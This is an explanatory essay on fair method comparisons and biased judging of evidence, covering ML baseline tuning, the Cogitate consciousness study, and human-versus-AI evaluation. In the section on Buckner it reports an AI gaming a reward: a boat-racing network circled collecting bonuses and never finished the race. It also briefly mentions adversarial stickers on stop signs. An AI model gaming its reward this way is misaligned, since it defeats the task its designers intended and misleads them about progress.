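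Inventors of new training procedures had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When they tuned every procedure carefully, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for the largest models they tested.

Tuning every model the same way can preserve their ranking even when the tuning method is bad. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) deliberately tuned every model on the data used for its final score. The scores were too high, but the ranking barely changed because every model gained about the same amount. The inflated scores would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how well a model will work on new data.

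Another remedy is to let someone with no stake in the result run the test. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which an independent researcher, Kovács, ran 85 SMOTE-type methods on 104 datasets. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the ten best methods averaged between 0.901 and 0.904. The best beat the original SMOTE by less than 0.01, even though researchers had announced winners in many earlier papers.

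Independent testers may know less about a method than its inventor, and may not get the best results from it. Heres and colleagues therefore suggest that a company planning a trial should ask its competitor how to dose the competitor's drug. Researchers could similarly ask a rival method's inventors which settings to use.

They could also try their method on the tests that its rival's inventors chose. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, using two pairs of methods for analysing biological data. Three of the four methods did worse on their rival's tests, mainly because the datasets were different. Nießl and colleagues don't attribute this to bias alone, since a method may work best in the field it was designed for. Four methods are too few to show how often this happens.

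The choice of tests can decide a close comparison even when nobody is trying to favour either side. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public leaderboards that rank models by average score. In more than half of the comparisons between leading models, the winner failed at least one of three checks: whether its lead was more than negligible, whether it won on more than 60 percent of the tests, and whether it would stay ahead without a few of its most favourable tests.

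Researchers who can't retest a baseline can at least use the best score its inventors reported. Ritzert found fewer outdated scores on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public list of the best results. But the best of many published scores is partly lucky. If 20 papers report scores for the same method and chance moves each score by about half a point, the highest will be about 0.9 points too high on average, and a new method would have to beat the old one's luckiest result. Rerunning the settings behind the best score several times is safer.

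### What counts as equal effort

Giving each method "the same effort" could mean the same number of tries, the same computing time or the same amount of expert attention, and the winner may depend on which we choose. Suppose method A scores 70 on average across its settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while method B averages 69, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Settings tried for each | Best score of A | Best score of B |
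|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| 30 | 72.0 | 73.1 |

With one try each, A wins by a point. With four tries each they are level, and with 30 B wins by about a point. Suppose one try takes an hour with A and ten hours with B. If each gets 30 hours of computing, A gets 30 tries and B only 3, so A wins by 72.0 to 70.7. Each of these comparisons gives the methods either the same number of tries or the same computing time.

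Real comparisons have the same difficulty. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tried 200 settings for every combination of method and dataset. It often found good settings long before the ranking of the methods became stable, and it suggests 25 to 50 tries as a practical compromise. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for medical data, gives each method the same number of hours, but notes that this doesn't make the searches equally thorough, because some methods take longer to train or fail more often.

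Programs can apply the same time limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which three systems were given the same limit. Two stopped when the time ran out, but the third, the authors' own, checked the limit only between rounds of work, so it could run over. The paper recommends publishing the time each system actually took.

Expert attention is the hardest kind of effort to equalise. An established method often has default settings refined over many years, so a new method may need more tuning to catch up. But the new method's inventor may understand it far better than anyone in the comparison understands the old one. McGreivy and Hakim point out that even specialists with years of experience find it hard to predict which standard method will be fastest for a given equation. A newcomer could therefore spend a month on the baseline and still choose a slow method.

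Ease of tuning is an advantage in a practical tool, so it is best to show results for several levels of effort and let users look up their own. A small company that can make only one attempt should choose method A, and a laboratory that can make 30 long ones should choose B.

However, it isn't evidence that a theory is true, because the cause of the trout's decline doesn't depend on how much time Lind has to adjust his model. He and Moreau should both keep improving their models until further work no longer changes which one fits better, then test both models on records that neither has used.

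## Unequal scrutiny, and tests designed jointly by rivals

Suppose Lind and Moreau test their models of the lake on new records, and Moreau's fits better. Lind will probably check the records for mistakes, though he might not have done so if his own model had fitted better. The checking does no harm by itself and may turn up a real mistake. But if each of them checks only the results they dislike, the mistakes left in each one's evidence will mostly favour that person's own theory.

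### Two studies of the death penalty

Biased assimilation is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits us. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it doesn't.

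The psychologists had made up both studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they brought in the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half the students read that the before-and-after study had found a deterrent effect, and the other half read that the study of neighbouring states had found one. A general preference for one method therefore couldn't explain the results.

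The students rated how well the researchers had done each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found a deterrent effect about 3 points above the other, while opponents rated it about 2 points below. Many of their criticisms were sensible, but they mostly applied them to the study whose result they disliked. After reading both studies, students on each side said they held their original opinion more strongly, which the psychologists called attitude polarisation.

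Experts have the same tendency. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney reported sending 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but gave different results. The reviewers judged the manuscript much more harshly when the results contradicted their own theoretical views.

It can be reasonable to trust an unwelcome study less. Suppose Lind is 90 percent sure that warming caused the trout's decline, and that fertiliser is the only alternative. He thinks 80 percent of studies are sound and find the right cause, while the other 20 percent are faulty and equally likely to point to either cause. If a new study points to warming, he should put the chance that it is sound at 88 percent. If it points to fertiliser, he should put it at only 44 percent, because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a faulty study.

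But if he reads one study of each kind, he should still be 90 percent sure afterwards. Each study's result is nine times as probable if it is right about the cause, so the two cancel out. Lind would count his opinion twice if he marked down the unwelcome study because of that opinion and then used the lower mark to decide how far the study should change it. With the figures of 88 and 44 percent, the two studies together would seem to favour warming by about 6 to 1, and he would end up 98 percent sure.

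### Considering the opposite

Lord and Lepper repeated the experiment with Elizabeth Preston in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or a juror. These students were about as biased as those who received no such instruction. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This second group showed neither the unequal ratings nor the polarisation.

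The second instruction may have worked better because it gave the students something definite to do. People who rate a study harshly usually think they are already being objective. If Lind finds a gap in records that count against him, he can ask whether he would have rejected them for that gap if they had supported him.

Later research casts doubt on the polarisation finding. The 1979 experiment relied on students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found polarisation in such reports, but not when they measured people's attitudes before and after. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They found no sign that contrary evidence strengthened people's original views. The finding of unequal ratings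 has held up better. Biased assimilation therefore probably slows people's learning more often than it moves their views away from the evidence.

### Isolated demands for rigor

The blogger Scott Alexander named a related fault in *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* (2014). He imagined the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who said that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief. When ranchers catch him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so nobody can own a cow. But when he wants his money back from the bank, he accepts the ordinary idea of identity.

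Lind would be making an isolated demand for rigor if he refused to accept the fertiliser theory until someone had added fertiliser to randomly chosen lakes. That experiment would provide excellent evidence, but he accepts his own theory even though nobody has warmed randomly chosen lakes.

Demanding stronger evidence from one side is justified if its claim was less probable to begin with. Suppose we accept a theory only when its odds reach 19 to 1. For a theory that starts at even odds, we need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. For one that starts at 1 to 100, such as the theory that a rival angling club has been poisoning the trout, we need a ratio of 1,900.

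The cost of a mistake can also justify a higher standard. Suppose a needless ban on fertiliser would cost 300,000 euros, and failing to ban a harmful fertiliser would cost 100,000. The council should ban fertiliser only if it is more than 75 percent sure that fertiliser killed the trout. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 25 percent. But Lind can't use these costs as evidence about what killed the trout.

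Anyone can say that a theory they dislike was improbable from the start. We have more reason to believe them if they explained why before they saw the evidence, and if they are just as strict with improbable theories on their own side.

### Two theories of consciousness

Someone who considers the opposite still has to judge their own fairness. In an adversarial collaboration, an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and write down what each theory predicts before anyone collects the data. Each side states its own predictions, which makes a straw man less likely. Both sides also approve the method before they know which theory the results will support, so the losing side can less easily find fault with it afterwards.

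The Cogitate study used this method to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) explain both theories and set out the study's plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. It starts from the fact that the brain does a lot of work unconsciously, in many specialised areas at once. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections broadcasts it across the brain. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, about a quarter of a second after something appears. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an important part of the network.

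Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from experience. It holds that every experience belongs to a subject, has a structure, is specific and definite, and forms a whole. Tononi and his colleagues conclude that a physical system can have such experiences only if its parts affect one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. A camera's sensor does not meet this requirement, because each light detector works on its own and would do the same if the sensor were cut in half. A quantity called phi measures how fully a system meets the requirement. The theory's supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the brain, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections.

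Earlier experiments had done little to decide between such theories. Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing theories of consciousness*, found that most publications on consciousness dealt with only one theory. Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021), in *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, examined 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted using at least one of four leading theories. Yaron and colleagues could predict whether an experiment supported a given theory from the researchers' choice of methods alone. Most of the researchers had connected their findings to a theory afterwards, instead of testing a prediction made in advance.

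The choice of method can favour one theory without anyone cheating. In the lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) describes an experiment in which activity towards the front of the brain fell considerably when participants no longer had to report what they saw. Researchers who ask for reports are therefore more likely to find evidence for a theory that emphasises the front of the brain, and they may have chosen the method because it suits the theory they believe.

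### How Cogitate worked

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which follows blood flow in the brain, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. MRI shows where activity occurs but is slow, while magnetic recording is fast but less precise about location. Electrodes are fast and precise, but they record only where surgeons have put them.

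All participants did the same task. They saw faces, objects, letters and invented letters one at a time, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters were clearly visible but irrelevant to the task. This let the researchers look for brain activity that accompanies seeing a picture, whether or not the viewer needs the picture for the task.

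Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and endorsed three predictions for each theory, with rules for what would count as passing or failing. Teams that favoured neither theory then collected and analysed the data, with at least two laboratories using each recording method. For the scans and magnetic recordings, they refined the analysis on a third of the data before running it on the rest.

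### What happened to each prediction

The first prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. The researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether a participant was looking at a face or an object. On the electrode recordings, the program was right more than 95 percent of the time with activity from the back of the brain and about 70 percent with activity from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

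That fit both theories. But the program could also use activity at the back of the brain to identify which way a face was turned, and it mostly couldn't do this with prefrontal activity. If the workspace broadcasts everything we are conscious of, that information should have been in the prefrontal cortex too. Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back of the brain didn't improve the program's accuracy. Integrated information theory had predicted this, but workspace theory is also consistent with it.

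The second prediction was about timing. According to integrated information theory, activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience does. Of the 657 electrodes there, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown, which was enough for the theory to pass this test under the agreed rules. However, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

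Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because each event changes what the person is conscious of. The planned analysis found a response to the picture's appearance at 123 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, but it didn't find the predicted pair of bursts at any of them. A later, less restrictive search found one electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted.

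The third prediction was about connections between brain areas. Integrated information theory predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with the early visual areas, which handle simple features, for as long as the picture was shown. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex. The planned measure didn't detect it in the predicted time window, but a measure the researchers added did. They also used the added measure to test integrated information theory's prediction, and again found only brief connections.

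| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | Mainly at the back: confirmed | Also in the prefrontal cortex: confirmed for faces and objects, mostly not for direction |
| When the activity occurs | As long as the picture lasts: confirmed, but not for direction | Bursts at appearance and disappearance: only the first found |
| Which areas connect | Lasting links within the back: not found | Brief links between front and back: found only with the added measure |

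### What the study could settle

Ferrante and colleagues name no overall winner and invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They acknowledge that the study tested only where each theory locates consciousness in the brain. It didn't calculate phi or test the general idea that consciousness is broadcasting. Supporters could therefore keep the core of either theory and change its claim about location, which belongs to what Lakatos called the protective belt.

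The agreed rules treated the first prediction as critical for workspace theory but not for integrated information theory, which is about how a system affects itself rather than what an outside observer can read from it. A failure on that prediction would therefore have counted less against integrated information theory, so counting passes and failures would be misleading even if the neutral teams had made no mistakes.

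Passing a test also counts for little if the rival theory would have passed it too. Dehaene objects that any physiologist would have expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture, since visual neurons respond even under general anaesthesia. Workspace theory also predicts this activity but classifies it as unconscious. If he is right, the likelihood ratio for this result is close to 1. The study can't show whether the activity was conscious, because it didn't compare pictures that people saw with pictures they missed. The consortium planned a second experiment to make this comparison, but according to Dehaene it had not published the results by February 2026.

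Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) that several theories share the predictions that Cogitate tested. For example, some theories according to which we are conscious of something when the brain represents its own states also predict detailed information in the prefrontal cortex, so its absence counts against them too. The failure of a shared prediction can lower the probability of all the theories that make it, but it can't show which of them is best.

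### The missing second burst

The most damaging result for workspace theory was the missing second burst when a picture disappeared. Dehaene replies that participants probably didn't notice the disappearance, because it told them nothing useful and they had started thinking about something else. Melloni and colleagues had already written in their protocol that the second burst should occur "if this offset is consciously detected". But the study had no way to check whether participants detected it, and Ferrante and colleagues consider the change from a picture to a blank screen an obvious change in experience.

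The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how likely participants were to notice the disappearance. Suppose workspace theory gives a 90 percent chance of finding a second burst if they notice and a 10 percent chance if they don't, while a rival theory gives 10 percent either way. The missing burst then favours the rival by about 6 to 1 if participants are 95 percent likely to notice, but by less than 2 to 1 if they are only 50 percent likely to notice.

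Dehaene, Melloni and two colleagues have since tested the explanation. According to workspace theory, the workspace can handle only one thing at a time, so a picture that occupies it should delay a decision about something else. The researchers showed participants the same kinds of picture and asked them to make a decision about a sound. Dehaene reports that the appearance of a picture delayed the decision considerably, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task, while its disappearance caused hardly any delay.

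This experiment could have contradicted Dehaene's explanation, so it supports it better than his word would. But it measures consciousness by interference with another task, which assumes part of workspace theory. It would not convince someone who thinks we can be conscious of a blank screen without making our other decisions more slowly.

Dehaene also thinks that the study's electrodes and scanners were too coarse to pick up detailed information in the prefrontal cortex, where neurons that respond to different things are mixed together. He cites recordings from single neurons in monkeys that show such detail. This is a good reason to give less weight to the study's failure to find that information. However, the leaders of both theories had agreed before the study that its combination of methods was the most powerful and conclusive.

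Supporters of integrated information theory gave a similar reply about the missing synchrony. They pointed out that the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and suggested that the predicted frequency might have been wrong. A reader who accepts one side's complaint about the electrodes should take the other side's equally seriously.

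### A dispute about pseudoscience

Critics began attacking the study almost two years before it appeared in *Nature*. The New York Times (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for the journal in July 2023. He doubted that it really tested the theories, because it hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

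One of the letter's complaints was that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. This is true, but the experiment hadn't tested the core of workspace theory either, and applying the complaint to only one of the two theories is an isolated demand for rigor. The critics had a better reason to hold the theory they attacked to a higher standard, since it implies that even plants might be slightly conscious. Someone who finds that hard to believe can reasonably give the theory a low prior probability and ask for stronger evidence, but finding a theory improbable is not a reason to call it unscientific.

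The study doesn't seem to have changed the minds of the theories' supporters. When Melloni presented the first results in 2023, she quoted Kahneman's view that "No one changes their mind". The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the New York Times that the most we can hope for is that other people will change theirs. If so, we should judge a collaboration by its effect on researchers who had not already chosen a side, and nobody seems to have measured that effect yet.

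### The next test

Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan a similar experiment with macaques and mice. They will record from individual neurons, which should answer Dehaene's complaint about coarse measurements. They will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex on some trials. Workspace theory predicts that this will change the information researchers can read from areas further back, while integrated information theory predicts that the information will survive. Disrupting an area can show whether the rest of the brain depends on it, whereas the Cogitate recordings could show only that activity in an area accompanies seeing.

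The rules are also stricter, because the researchers will count a result as strong evidence only if its Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses, favours either one by more than 10 to 1. They now consider workspace theory only weakly committed to the second burst.

Another part of the theory has changed. In the 2023 protocol, workspace activity could stop after the first burst while the person went on seeing the picture. In the 2026 protocol, the workspace actively maintains the picture for as long as the person is conscious of it. If prefrontal activity in macaques lasted as long as the picture, this would therefore support the new version but not the one Cogitate tested.

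### Adding up the evidence

Testing theories two at a time is slow. A survey mentioned in The New York Times counted 29 theories of consciousness, which would make 406 pairs. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, writes that each collaboration costs millions of dollars, takes several years and covers only a few experiments, and that testing may have to start again if the losing side revises its theory. He proposes collecting the evidence that supporters have put forward for each theory, quantifying its strength, and comparing the theories on that basis.

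This would use much more of the evidence. But Yaron and colleagues found that researchers' methods predict which theory their results support, so a high total may mean only that a theory has many supporters who use methods that favour it. Assessors would have to correct for this before comparing the totals.

Another collaboration, Intrepid, plans to combine results in a way that avoids this problem. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, supporters of each theory register their predictions before each experiment, and the researchers then use a Bayesian comparison to see which theory predicted the results best. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from the same project, notes that supporters may have to add assumptions they aren't sure of so that every theory makes a prediction for every experiment, and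 that an experiment may then test something peripheral to their theory.

Supporters could deal with this by saying how confident they are. Suppose theory A gives a particular result a 90 percent chance in each of three experiments, theory B gives it 50 percent, and it occurs in two of them. The probability of these three outcomes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under A and 0.125 under B. The evidence therefore favours B by about 1.5 to 1, although the result A predicted occurred twice and B gave even odds each time. If A's supporters had claimed only 75 percent confidence, the evidence would have slightly favoured A.

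Ferrante and colleagues also want a formal way to combine results that accounts for how central each prediction is to its theory. Stated probabilities would partly provide this, because a failed prediction counts less against a theory if its supporters had said they were unsure of it. If Dehaene had said in 2023 how likely participants were to notice a picture disappearing, readers could have worked out how much the missing burst should count against his theory.

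## Comparing AI systems with people

Researchers also run experiments to choose between theories about artificial intelligence. One theory is that a program such as ChatGPT solves problems much as people do, and another is that it only imitates people who have solved them. The usual test is to give people and programs the same task and compare their scores. This can go wrong in the same ways as a comparison of two drugs, with the added difficulty that the judges belong to one of the groups they are judging.

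### An inflated picture of human ability

Most of the programs in this dispute are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, examines four common reasons for saying that these networks are nothing like human minds: they need too much data, fail on slightly altered inputs, can't be understood, and learn tricks for scoring points instead of solving the problem. Buckner thinks such critics often share a bias he calls anthropofabulation, which means taking human abilities as the standard for intelligence while also exaggerating them.

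He first described the bias in research on animals. In some studies, human children took a test on a parent's lap, while chimpanzees took it with a stranger behind Plexiglas. Anyone who assumes that children don't need such help will attribute the whole difference in scores to intelligence. This mistake resembles the nirvana approach, except that it idealises humans rather than institutions.

Critics charge that AI systems need far more data than people do. Researchers often train image networks on 14 million labelled pictures, while children seem to learn what a new toy is after seeing it once. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000.

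Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. People take in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so a child who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain then replays the experience during sleep, and Buckner puts the total at tens of thousands of examples. This is a fair answer about the toy, although views a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the child can't learn much from each one. The answer is weaker for Go, because even if Lee Sedol had gone over every game a hundred times, he would have had 5 million games' worth of practice, a twentieth of AlphaGo's.

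Networks can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. In one example, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers then added a pattern too faint for people to see, and the network labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Other networks have confidently identified patterns that look meaningless to people as familiar objects.

The psychologists Zhou and Firestone suspected that the test explained part of this difference. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can say that a picture shows nothing in particular. When people also had to choose from a list, they tended to pick the network's label. Buckner also cites a study in which networks trained only on altered pictures classified ordinary ones well, so the faint patterns seem to carry real information that people miss. This makes the errors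 less bizarre, but Buckner accepts that they are still dangerous if a sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign.

The complaint that nobody can see why a network gave a particular answer applies to people as well. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers ask people to choose something, secretly hand them a different option, and ask why they chose the option they were handed. Most people readily give reasons, often without noticing the switch. Buckner concludes that the reasons people give may justify a decision without having caused it. He grants that we may have good reason to demand more from machines. A bank that uses one program for a million loan applications does have good reason, because a fault in the program would affect far more people than one clerk's prejudice.

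The last charge is that networks that learn from rewards sometimes collect the reward without doing the job. OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles, picking up bonuses and never finishing the race. Buckner compares it with people playing *Fallout 4* who found that building statues earned a little experience, and spent twelve hours putting up and dismantling tens of thousands of them. Nobody thinks these players misunderstood the game, but they could tell us what the point of it is, whereas the boat-racing network couldn't. The comparison therefore shows that exploiting a badly designed score doesn't prove a lack of understanding, but it doesn't show that the network understood racing.

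Buckner argues that a fault can't distinguish networks from people if people have it too. In the terms used earlier, the fault's likelihood ratio is close to 1. He doesn't claim to have proved that networks think as people do.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, English speakers stumble over sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar.

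Psychologists who study babies rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When an object floats in mid-air in a puppet show, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so one project raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

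Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines equally fair. One is to give machines human limitations. A team passed pictures through a model of the human eye before feeding them to networks, and then altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. The alterations had to be so large that people who only glimpsed the picture called it a dog too. Another is to give people a machine's limitations, as Zhou and Firestone did with the list of labels.

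Researchers can also adapt the task to each side. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly failed once the patch shrank below a certain size. Networks got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects differently. But the researchers had chosen patches that suited people. When another team chose patches that suited networks, the networks also failed suddenly.

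Some differences between AI systems and people remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine image networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on the task. Neither human eyesight, a list of labels nor a mismatched task can explain the failure, so Firestone takes it as a sign of a real difference between those networks and human vision.

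Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily suspect a language model of succeeding without competence, like a student who cheats, but seldom ask whether it failed despite its competence, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight.

A good example is a study that found people were better than language models at matching distant subjects and verbs in nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

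A model may also fail a test because of how it has to answer. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or measure which sentence it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the model doesn't have to state a judgement about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A child may fail such a test because she misunderstands the question.

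The danger is that a model's defenders can always find another excuse. In one dispute, models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which these models did badly. This reply is useful because we can test it. If it is right, models that can count by running a short program should do well on the scrambled puzzles. If they don't, the defenders should drop this explanation.

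Good scores need the same treatment. A program that has memorised a huge list of sums can't add, because it will fail on a sum that isn't on the list. Testing it on new sums would distinguish it from a program that uses a general method, which can add even if people use a different method. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a method just because it isn't ours.

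### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models, language models that write out their working before they answer. The team used four kinds of puzzle that it could make harder in small steps. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

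The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size and was about zero with ten disks. As the puzzles neared that size, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the instructions hardly helped. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes Shojaee's team to conclude that these models do not think, and objects that thinking is a matter of degree. The team wrote only that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems beyond a certain difficulty, although their paper's title suggests the stronger claim.

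The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with help from Anthropic's model Claude, which he listed as an author. He later said that the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Two of its objections are still worth answering.

The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and could produce only a limited amount of text. For some of them the limit was 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). If a move takes about 10 tokens, thirteen disks need about 82,000, so those models couldn't have given the full answer. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models failed there too. Lawsen also asked models for a short program to print the moves for fifteen disks, and they wrote one that worked. This suggests that they had the method in some form, although many textbooks contain such programs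 and the models may have remembered one.

The other objection concerns a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Shojaee's team wrongly counted the models as failing on versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. But one of the models also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven crossings.

The team didn't test any people, so we don't know whether people would have done better. Suppose a careful solver makes one mistake every 200 moves and can't take a move back.

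| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The solver is equally careful throughout, but almost always succeeds with three disks and almost never with ten. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse in the success rate of anyone who makes occasional slips, whether or not they can think.

A matched group of people would have had to type out the moves without disks, paper or a chance to correct them. Ten disks would take 51 minutes at three seconds a move, and many people would probably give up, as the models may have done when they wrote less. If the people had failed too, the Tower of Hanoi results would have been no evidence that the models lacked something people have. But most people might have solved the river puzzle with three pairs, and neither the limit on output nor a long series of moves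 could have explained that difference between them and the models.

These models make slips on the Tower of Hanoi, which an ordinary program can solve perfectly. That is a good objection to using them for tasks that need a thousand exact steps, but it doesn't bear on whether they reason as people do, because people make slips too.

### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers that it does. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they considered. The first includes ordinary conversation, the second includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctorate-level problems in several fields, and the third consists of revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first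 two levels, and noted that few people reach the third.

A comment described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* accuses sceptics of double standards. Sceptics fault language models for making things up, though people have false memories and often assert them confidently. Sceptics also expect a generally intelligent machine to master every field, which no person does. The comment argues that we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads, and should do the same for machines.

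The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a single confident falsehood rules out intelligence, since nobody is intelligent by that standard. But the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments on the Daily Nous article, gave a good reason to treat the same behaviour differently in people and AI systems. A large enough table of ready-made answers could hold a conversation without being intelligent. When a person without a phone answers well, we know that the answer came from a human brain. Maudlin thinks that taking into account how a system came about is proper reasoning, not bias.

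By Bayes' theorem, the same exam result can be weaker evidence of understanding in an AI model than in a person. Suppose a person who understands the law has a 90 percent chance of passing a law exam, and one who doesn't has a 2 percent chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 45 in favour of understanding. A model that has read thousands of old exams might have the same 90 percent chance if it understands the law, but a 50 percent chance if it doesn't, so the ratio for its pass would be only 1.8. We can therefore ask for more evidence from the model without applying a double standard. The amount of extra evidence needed should shrink as the problems become less like anything the model has read.

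Other readers questioned the comment's definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. The comment dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition is itself based on humans, and that controlling a body is one of the things people can do. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The comment says an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent, but Conner thought this claim needed much more detail and argument.

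In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly complain that the comment succeeds by weakening what "artificial general intelligence" used to mean. They also argue that high scores on standard tests don't show that a system can cope with unfamiliar situations, and that the same answer can come from very different processes.

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment cited as evidence that people and language models use different processes. His team asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify the ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people justified theirs by referring to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language.

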